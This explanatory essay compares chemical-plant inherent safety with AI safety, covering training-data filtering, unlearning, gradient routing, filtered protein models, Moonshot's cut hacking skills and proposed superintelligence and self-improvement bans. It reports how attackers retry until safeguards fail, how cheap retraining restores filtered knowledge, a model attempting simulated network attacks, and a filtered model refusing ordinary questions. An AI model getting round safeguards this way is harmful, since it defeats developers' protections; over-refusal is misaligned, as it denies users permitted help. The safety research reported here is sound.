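The premise about harm is true only of harms that require specialised abilities, such as knowing in detail how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A fraudster who wants a convincing email needs only a model that writes well, and no developer would leave out that ability. The argument therefore covers only a few abilities, but they include some of those that could do the most damage.

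The premise about misuse is almost true by definition, but it is hard to verify that a capability is missing. An inspector can see that a tank is empty, whereas AI developers have to rely on indirect tests. In the method Clymer and colleagues describe, testers list the ways in which people or the system might cause a catastrophe, design tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and train the model on them. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the capability. The weak point is the list, because testers are unlikely to think of every strategy or of the software that people may later build around the model.

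Whether a capability can be left out seems to depend on the capability. Ziosi and colleagues cite emerging evidence that models can robustly lack knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering, but not simpler tendencies such as producing abusive text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes changes to the training data as potentially powerful, but warns that experiments with them can be expensive, slow and prone to error.

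### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

Chemists can list their hazards in advance because they can look up how toxic a substance such as chlorine is before ordering any. AI developers find out much of what a model can do only after training it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their models.

Chemists' lists of hazards have gaps too, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The effect of CFCs on the ozone layer was a surprise, and Hendershot expects engineers to keep discovering some hazards only when a plant is running. AI developers also don't need a complete list to leave out the worst hazards they have identified. But they still lack the reliable way chemists have to trace each hazard to its source. Tse and colleagues write that research has not yet established which training texts produce which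 capabilities.

A model may gain a hazardous capability from general skill. If a company never brings phosgene or its ingredients onto a site, there will normally be no phosgene there. But a model that has learned general chemistry and can reason well might work out some of what a filter removed from its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unanswered question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed the filters.

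The usual reply is that some hazards depend on practical details that appear in few publications and that a model may not be able to work out by reasoning alone, while others, such as finding flaws in software, are close to ordinary skills that developers want their models to have. Filtering is far more promising for the first group, but even there the objection grows stronger as models get better at original research. A filter that works on today's models may not work as well on much stronger ones.

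**Users can supply the missing knowledge.** A chatbot can get missing information from a document that a user pastes in or a search tool fetches, whereas nobody outside a plant can fill its empty tank. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that filtering restricts what the model has learned, not what it can do with information that somebody gives it. With an open-weight model, a user can also train the missing knowledge back in.

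But such a user first has to know what is missing, find it and judge whether it is correct, so the model saves them less work. A developer that withholds its weights can also control the search tool and any further training. A filtered model still needs added protections, and Tse and colleagues recommend using filtering with other defences. The combination may work better than either alone, because a filter on a search tool achieves little if the model already has the knowledge.

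**The same knowledge is useful for defence.** A model that lacks detailed virology can't help design a virus, but it may also be less useful to people developing vaccines. In computer security, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. Tse and colleagues say that defenders who can run an open-weight model on their own machines respond faster and depend less on a few suppliers. Z.AI publishes such models, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is plausible.

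As with pesticides and petrol, the dangerous property is also the useful one. Chemical companies partly solved this problem by making methyl isocyanate only where they needed it and using it at once. A developer could similarly leave the specialised knowledge out of the model it offers to everyone and keep it in a separate model for vetted specialists. That model would still need guarding, and a small hospital or a researcher in a poor country might not get access to it. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much the knowledge helps defenders and how many of them the vetting would exclude.

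### Differences that favour leaving a capability out

Two other differences make the case for leaving out the hazard stronger for AI than for chemicals. A capability isn't used up, and once a model's weights are published, any number of people can copy them. A chemical company can limit a disaster by storing less of a dangerous substance, but there is no close equivalent for a published model that can help make a poison.

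Failures of the added protections are also less random. Valves stick by chance, but a person attacking an AI system can keep trying until something works. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000, and someone sends 1,000 different versions. If each version has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one gets through is:

1 – 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A persistent attacker thus has a better than even chance of defeating a safeguard whose failure rate would be respectable for a safety valve. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers who control access to a model can reduce the odds by blocking people who keep trying, but they lose that option if they lose control of access.

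### Hazards of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines "hazard" differently from Hendershot. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes a hazard as a state of the system in which a loss can occur, such as an uncontrolled release of chemicals. Hendershot saw the hazard at Bhopal as a property of the methyl isocyanate, but under Leveson's definition it would be the release, which depended on the equipment, the staff, the managers and the pressure to save money.

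Leveson stresses that software can cause an accident without failing, by doing exactly what its developers intended in a setting where that is unsafe. She cites an explosion at a Shell plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, where features the designers had deliberately included in the control software made a reaction harder for operators to control.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's approach to AI and concludes that technical choices about the model can't make a system safe on their own. One of his examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Officials had relied on software that classified people by risk, partly based on their ethnicity and income. The harm came from what officials fed into the software, how they used the results and how hard it was for families to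 challenge the results, even though the software had no hazardous capability in the sense used here.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) object more directly to relying on data filtering. In *From Silos to Systems*, they argue that people who study the training data or the model in isolation will overlook hazards that come from interactions between the parts. For example, a model that has learned nothing about poisons could look them up once somebody connects it to a search engine.

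This is a good reason not to call any model inherently safe by itself, but it doesn't justify leaving hazardous capabilities in. Leveson also wants designers to build safety in from the beginning, because a finished complex system is very hard to check and changes made then are likely to cause new problems. Kletz gave much the same reason for choosing a safer process before building the plant. A model without a hazardous capability also leaves fewer ways for the whole system to reach a dangerous state.

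The systems approach is hardest to follow with open-weight models, because the developer doesn't know what other people will build around them. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer filter requests, watch for misuse or withdraw the model, so its choices about training are among the few protections that may still work. A company that runs its own model for a known purpose can do much more, including redesigning the work around it. Dobbe adds that such a careful analysis may show when people should not use an AI system at all.

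## AI models trained without hazardous knowledge

Since 2025, several groups have tested data filtering by training pairs of models, one on the full collection of text and one on a filtered version, and comparing what they can do.

### Flagging and removing documents

The most detailed public account of the method comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted a model that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons. As a stand-in they used related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself. Their filter works in stages:

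1. A language model draws up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the target subjects.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contain fewer than two and go straight into the training set.
3. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to be hazardous.
4. The program discards every document above a chosen threshold.

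The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training. For the main phase of training, the team left it out and discarded everything that the word search flagged, which removed 8.4% of the documents. For a shorter final phase, they tried filtering with and without the classifier. The word search alone removed 9.4% of the documents, and adding the classifier cut this to 5.0%. Every model trained on a total of 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

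A filter can miss hazardous documents or remove harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a collection contained 100,000 hazardous documents, a filter with those error rates would remove 98,000 of them along with about 125,000 harmless ones, and would leave 2,000 behind. In a collection ten times as large, it would leave 20,000. Larger models also learn more from each example, so the hazardous documents that remain may matter more as models grow.

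Someone also has to choose which subjects to remove. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the method used to remove hazardous knowledge can also suppress a historical event or a political viewpoint. Filtering a public collection of text also affects the models that other developers train on it, and those developers may not know it was filtered.

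This objection seems to apply more to secret filtering than to filtering itself, but most filtering by large companies is fairly secret. OpenAI has said it removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training text of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

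### Measuring what a model loses

Researchers need two sets of tests, one for the hazardous subject and one for everything else. The usual test for hazardous biology is WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions, so random guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, close to the 50% they had set as the target for their unfiltered model. A high score therefore does not prove that a model knows much about hazardous biology.

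The team made two harder versions of the test. One keeps only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone. In the other, which has 1,076 questions, the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters (weights), did no better than guessing on the second version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of physical common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

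Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and scores on ordinary subjects did not drop significantly. They describe the fall as a third, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

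(33.7 – 30.8) ÷ (33.7 – 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filtered model answered about three fewer questions per hundred correctly. The unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so its score had little room to fall. A stricter threshold would have removed more training data, mostly ordinary chemistry and biology.

The same experiment showed that it is hard to judge a filter without training a model on its output. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier. The most accurate needed too much computation to run on the whole collection, so they used it only to recheck documents flagged by one that needed less. The trained model's score on hazardous questions then rose slightly instead of falling. They had measured the classifiers' accuracy on documents written by a language model, which probably differ from real web pages.

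### Filtering single words

Hazardous passages often appear inside harmless documents, so removing whole documents also discards useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

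The classifier marks each token as medical or not based on the words around it, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. In one version of the method, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. The other version replaces each medical token with a blank.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models did slightly worse in biology and not measurably worse in other subjects.

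The largest model with blanked tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 as much computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

A model that knows nothing about a subject might be unable to recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model with blanked tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered models learn to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough to refuse a whole subject, but not to separate its dangerous topics from its safe ones.

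The labels came from models far more capable than the ones being trained. A company building the most capable model in the world would have no stronger model to label its data. When the classifier was otherwise good, even a small increase in label errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but only if the developer can discard more harmless text and train a larger model.

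### Removing knowledge before or after training

Researchers compare filtering with unlearning by retraining a model on the missing subject and measuring how much text it needs to match an unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues did this with 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The last row of the table covers a method they developed.

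| Method | Biology text needed to restore the subject |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to removable parts of the network | 92 million tokens |

O'Brien and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models. Earlier safeguards added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, while the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Even retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text undid the safeguards added after training, but it did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This is useful because many organisations retrain models on their own documents with no harmful intent.

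All three studies found that filtering resists retraining better than unlearning does, but the size of the advantage depends on the experiment. For Rathi and Radford's largest model, restoring medical knowledge took only 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after token removal. Filtering probably has the advantage because unlearning changes how a model uses its knowledge, so retraining only has to reverse that change, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

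Besides filtering out documents about the target subjects, O'Brien and colleagues tried mixing false ones into the final phase of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the model's score on hazardous-knowledge questions. They suspect that the false documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to use clues in the questions.

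Filtering comes closer than unlearning to the permanence that chemical engineers ask of an inherent measure, but is still far from permanent once the weights are public. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the retraining runs in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing, since the WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

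If the model stays on its developer's servers, the gap lasts until the company fills it or somebody steals the weights.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach lets the model learn the hazardous subject, but only in a part of the network that the developer later deletes. *Gradient Routing* (2024) applied this to virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. After the deletion and some retraining on virology text, the model's prediction error was still 0.182 higher on hazardous biology, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary educational web text.

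Shilov and colleagues improved the method. It works as follows:

1. The developer reserves a small share of the network, about 3% of each layer in one experiment.
2. Text labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved share.
3. Text that is clearly harmless trains the network with the reserved share switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
4. Text with no confident label changes the whole network.
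5. After training, the developer sets the reserved share to zero.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Training on an unlabelled hazardous document still mostly changes the reserved share, probably because related knowledge is already there. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the hazard. As more of the Spanish text went unlabelled, filtering soon lost its effect, while the reserved share lost its effect more slowly.

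Reaching the same level of general knowledge took about 6% more computing. All these models were small, but hazardous knowledge leaked less into the rest of the network as they grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

With this approach, a single training run can produce both a public model and one for vetted specialists. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compares a core model with a version that has an extra part for a particular topic.

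*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) keeps the hazardous knowledge in a single model and trains the model to give hazardous answers only when the company's servers insert a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. This is an added protective system that depends on the company controlling the servers. It might suit a hosted model whose vetted users need the knowledge, but it could not protect an open-weight model.

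### Biological models without viral sequences

Some AI models learn from the sequences of proteins or DNA instead of text. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or to design new proteins. They might also help somebody design a dangerous virus, and developers usually publish the models' weights. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of two such models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, therefore left many viral sequences out of the training data.

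Maiwald and colleagues tested how well this works and how long it lasts. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the entries in the collection), while their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%).

In one test, each model ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean identical orders. On viral proteins, the unfiltered model's correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model size to the largest, while the filtered model, trained without viral proteins, gained 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered model gained 99% as much as the unfiltered one.

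The models also had trouble applying what they learned about one group of viruses to another. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data, the loss in performance was largely limited to those families. This is encouraging for filtering because it suggests that a model can't easily work out the missing material from what remains.

But retraining on the missing sequences restored most of the lost ability. The computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model, though the cost rose with model size and might become a barrier for much larger models. The sequences are also fairly easy to find because, unlike text about weapons, they are mostly public. The researchers conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data may also be necessary.

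These tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate the risk of harm from the scores. A model with modestly lower scores might be useless to a criminal or almost as useful as before.

### Knowledge in the prompt or from a search

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a filtered model can use information supplied with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models protected by circuit breaking, which disrupts the way a finished model processes hazardous text, could not use the abstracts, so the two safeguards complement each other. No combination of defences that the team tried withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the text.

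The researchers note that someone who can find the right text with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. This is a fair reply if the answer is a single fact, but less convincing if the model can explain a difficult paper or combine several. Rathi and Radford worry that very capable models might learn a missing subject from a few examples in the prompt. They add that such a model would have to reason about it at length, which would give monitoring systems more to detect, at least on the developer's own servers.

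A company that controls access to its model can benefit from this limit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the hazardous facts in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. Vaccine researchers could still use the facts, and the company could cut off the database without changing the model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried the idea on a model in public use, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. At launch, Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the tasks on which the model learns by trial and error, but kept general coding. The company said it did not want its open releases to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

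The previous model, Kimi K3, gave reason for concern. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models report that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

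Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the cuts. The test was to exploit real flaws in software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

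Removing the hacking material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model was still far better at hacking than K3. Its score was 47.7 points higher than K3's, and would have been 57.2 points higher without the cuts, so they prevented only about 17% of the increase.

The cuts met Moonshot's own standard because the released model scored below an existing open model. The benefit to the public is smaller, since a criminal could use the existing model instead.

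Most of the increase probably came from general skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it might fail, and test ideas until one works. Programmers do much the same when they fix ordinary bugs. A model that learns to do this well for harmless purposes can use much of that skill for harmful ones, even if it has never read about hacking.

Another possible explanation is that the filter missed some of the material or was applied too late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as K3 with a great deal of further training, much of it by trial and error. If so, the filter could not remove what K3 had already learned, and the experiment mostly tested filtering in the later stages of training. A better test would be to train a model of this size from the beginning without the material.

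### Facts and skills

The experiments measure different things, so their results are only roughly comparable. For each one, we can calculate the share of the targeted ability that the filter prevented. That ability is measured as the unfiltered model's lead over guessing in question-and-answer tests, and as its improvement over a smaller or older model in the last two rows.

| Subject | Test | Share of ability prevented |
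|---|---|---|
| Medicine (Rathi and Radford) | Exam questions | Nearly all |
| Weapons-related biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | Rating each answer separately | Nearly all |
| Weapons of several kinds (Chen and colleagues) | Multiple-choice questions | 33% |
| Viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | Predicting the effects of mutations | 64% |
| Hacking (Moonshot) | Exploiting real software flaws | 17% |

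The table broadly supports O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and tendencies. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a filter can find most of them, and a model can't easily work out the fact from general principles. A tendency such as writing abuse needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from ordinary text. In some experiments, filtering out toxic text made models less resistant to misuse.

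Hacking is a skill rather than a fact or a tendency. It draws on some facts, such as the known weaknesses of a particular program, and a filter can remove these much more easily than the skill itself. The 33% for weapons knowledge fits the pattern less well, since those questions mostly tested facts. A cautious filter threshold and a weak unfiltered model may explain it, so the result of filtering depends on the filter as well as the subject.

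The argument for filtering training data is strongest for projects such as making a biological weapon, which takes both specialised knowledge and practical laboratory skill. A filter that removes only one of these might prevent harm, if the person could not get it elsewhere. The argument is weaker for computer attacks, because the facts the model needs are in the code it is examining, and it may be able to find a new flaw by itself.

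Chen and colleagues suggest also filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its developers. This might keep a model from learning specific facts, such as how a particular monitoring system operates. It seems less likely to prevent deception in general, since fiction and history contain many examples of it.

Nobody knows how well these results will hold for the largest models. The filtered language models in the laboratory experiments had at most a few billion parameters, and K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. In most of the experiments, filtering removed more of the targeted ability from larger models than from smaller ones. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

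## Building narrower AI systems, or none

Filtering out particular subjects can't remove a hazard that comes from general skill, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking probably did. Some researchers and politicians therefore want developers to build more limited systems, or not to build the most capable ones.

Advocates of building narrower AI systems, or none, worry about general ability, which lets one system do almost anything a skilled person can, and about autonomy, which lets it pursue a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. Their proposals roughly match chemical engineers' strategies for inherently safer design.

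| Proposal | Closest chemical strategy | What developers would leave out | How it might come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tools | Substitute | A single system that can do everything | Somebody links the tools together |
| Systems that only predict and explain | Moderate | Goals and the power to act | Somebody writes a program that acts on the answers |
| A limit on training scale | Minimize | Very large training runs | Better methods achieve more with the same computing |
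| A ban | Avoid the hazard altogether | Any system above a certain level of ability | Developers elsewhere build it, or the law changes |

### Specialised tools and systems without goals

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, argued in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that people could have all the benefits of very capable AI without building a single all-purpose agent. Companies would develop a growing range of services, each for a limited task such as translating a text or designing a part. Drexler expected companies to automate AI research in the same way, using some tools to help build better ones, with no one system rebuilding itself.

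Replacing the general agent with a set of narrow tools is substitution. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) recommends similar designs, including systems that do not converse and AI built as modular infrastructure, but mainly because of chatbots' effects on users, jobs and the environment.

The weakness of the idea is that somebody can connect the tools. A program that passes work from a planning tool to a coding tool and then to a testing tool behaves much like a general agent, even though none of the tools is one. The market has also moved away from narrow tools. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that by September 2026 OpenAI's systems were routinely completing research tasks that would take the company's staff days. Customers want a system that does the whole job, so a company that sells only separate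 tools is at a disadvantage.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and colleagues proposed a different limit in a 2025 paper on "Scientist AI". One part of their system would propose theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The system would weigh many theories together instead of relying on only the most likely one. It would have no goals in the world and no means of acting on it.

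Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because it could consider more theories and estimate its uncertainty better. They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, the means to act and a goal, and they would keep only the intelligence. This corresponds to moderation in chemical engineering, because a Scientist AI might still know as much about viruses as any agent.

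An AI system designed to answer questions without having goals of its own can fairly easily be turned into one that pursues goals. A user could ask which action would best achieve some aim, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A short program could do the same without the user. By Hendershot's test, the absence of goals is barely an inherent safety feature, because goals can be added without changing the model. The design still removes the hazard of a system that hides its own aims from its developers. It offers much less protection against a person who wants to do harm and knows what to ask.

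Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guard. It would estimate the chance that another system's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. In that role it is an added protective system, and the arithmetic resembles that used for the chemical industry's protective layers. A limit that looks very strict for one action may be too loose for an agent that takes many. If the limit is one in a million per action, and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day that are all just under it, people should expect about 0.01 harmful actions a day, or three to four a year.

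### Limits on training scale

Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so a cap on the computing used in a run resembles a cap on a plant's inventory of hazardous material. Computing is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and one proposed threshold is 10²⁵. A modern AI chip does very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 10,000 chips would reach that total in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Runs of this size need large buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity, which makes them easier to find than most things a regulator might look for.

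A cruder approach is to limit data centres. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The bill went to committee.

The comparison with inventory fails in one important way, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing, while a tonne of methyl isocyanate stays equally poisonous. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a training run just under the cap would produce what takes 16 times as much computing today. The cap would have to keep falling, and each reduction would catch more ordinary software. A fixed cap therefore delays hazardous capabilities, and for how long depends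 on how fast methods improve.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the most far-reaching proposal so far, a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

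The bill would also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) between them describe these five:

- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it
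- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

One trait is enough, and the ban covers developing, possessing and funding such a system as well as deploying it.

A separate pause would start immediately for every system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this punishment to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

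The precursor list partly fixes the weakness of a limit on scale, because a small, efficient system with one of the traits would still be illegal. But the traits are hard to apply. Del Schlangen, who wrote the Reason article, points out that the sponsors themselves said today's models can already hack past restrictions and automate research. By that description, the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use. Casar is also right that it would not pause all AI, because narrower and smaller systems could continue. Deception is the vaguest trait on the list, because almost any system that writes well can write something misleading.

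Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weak by the standards of chemical safety, where engineers remove a tank of poison because of what it could do. But engineers can measure how much poison is in the tank, while tests for whether a model can "greatly accelerate" research give much less certain results. Schlangen also notes that the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

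According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities" from finished systems. Developers may not be able to do this, since current unlearning methods seem mostly to hide knowledge rather than remove it. If so, the department would have to order companies to retrain or delete a model.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But in the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. By early December it had not become law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes by the start of January 2027.

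### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs successively better AI. Casar told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority for the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already planned a temporary ban on recursive AI as part of a wider bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

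A runaway reaction is a close chemical parallel. In AI research, people do the cooling, because their part of the work limits how fast the cycle can turn. A simple formula gives the limit, if AI does its share of the work in no time at all:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 – share of the work that AI does)

| Share of the work that AI does | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
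| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit from people |

The top row is the share that Anthropic reported for August 2026. According to GovAI, AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The formula is too simple, because AI also helps people with the remaining 74%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The formula also ignores the supply of computing, which would limit the speed even if no people were involved. Even so, the last few steps matter a great deal, since under the formula going from 90% to 99% raises the limit more than everything before it.

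This supports setting the limit at a closed loop, where AI develops AI with no people involved. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes that position in a note on Anthropic's figures. Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI is far from having AI build its own successor, and that people can keep control as long as they remain at enough points in the process. Narayanan calls the closed loop "arguably a much more important and tractable target" for regulation than computing thresholds or superintelligence.

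Casar's proposed rule that people must take part in each cycle is also easier to write, because it concerns how a company organises its research and not what a model might be able to do. But it gives weaker protection, because it is procedural and a company in a hurry could reduce people's part to pressing a button. It would also split the supporters of narrow AI. Drexler saw the danger in a single powerful agent, not in the feedback that Casar's proposal targets, and his tools were supposed to automate research.

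### The objections that chemistry suggests

**The capabilities that make AI useful may also make it hazardous.** ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban a "profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. Supporters reply that a ban would not sacrifice these benefits. Casar expects medical breakthroughs from the systems that would remain legal, and biologists already get useful predictions from models trained only on protein data.

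The reply is convincing for problems that people have already defined, such as predicting a protein's shape, but much less so for open-ended research. A system that could plan and run a programme to cure a disease could probably also run one to advance AI or develop a weapon, so a ban on such systems would remove the benefit along with the hazard. How much benefit would be lost depends on how much narrow tools can do, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

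**Abstaining may move the risk to other developers.** President Trump describes AI as a race with China that the United States must win, and some people in the industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, favours an AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be needed, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

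Risk transfer is a more serious problem with AI than in chemistry. A chemical plant that moves a risk elsewhere at least protects its own neighbours. A country that chose not to build superintelligence would get no such protection if another country built it and lost control, because the harm could reach everyone.

The trade-off depends on what other developers would do. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a less careful rival abroad would have a 20% chance, and only the first to build the system affects the risk. If the careful developer stops, the risk is 20% multiplied by the chance that the rival continues. Stopping reduces the risk only if that chance is below 50%. An agreement that lowered the chance to 25% would reduce the risk to 5%.

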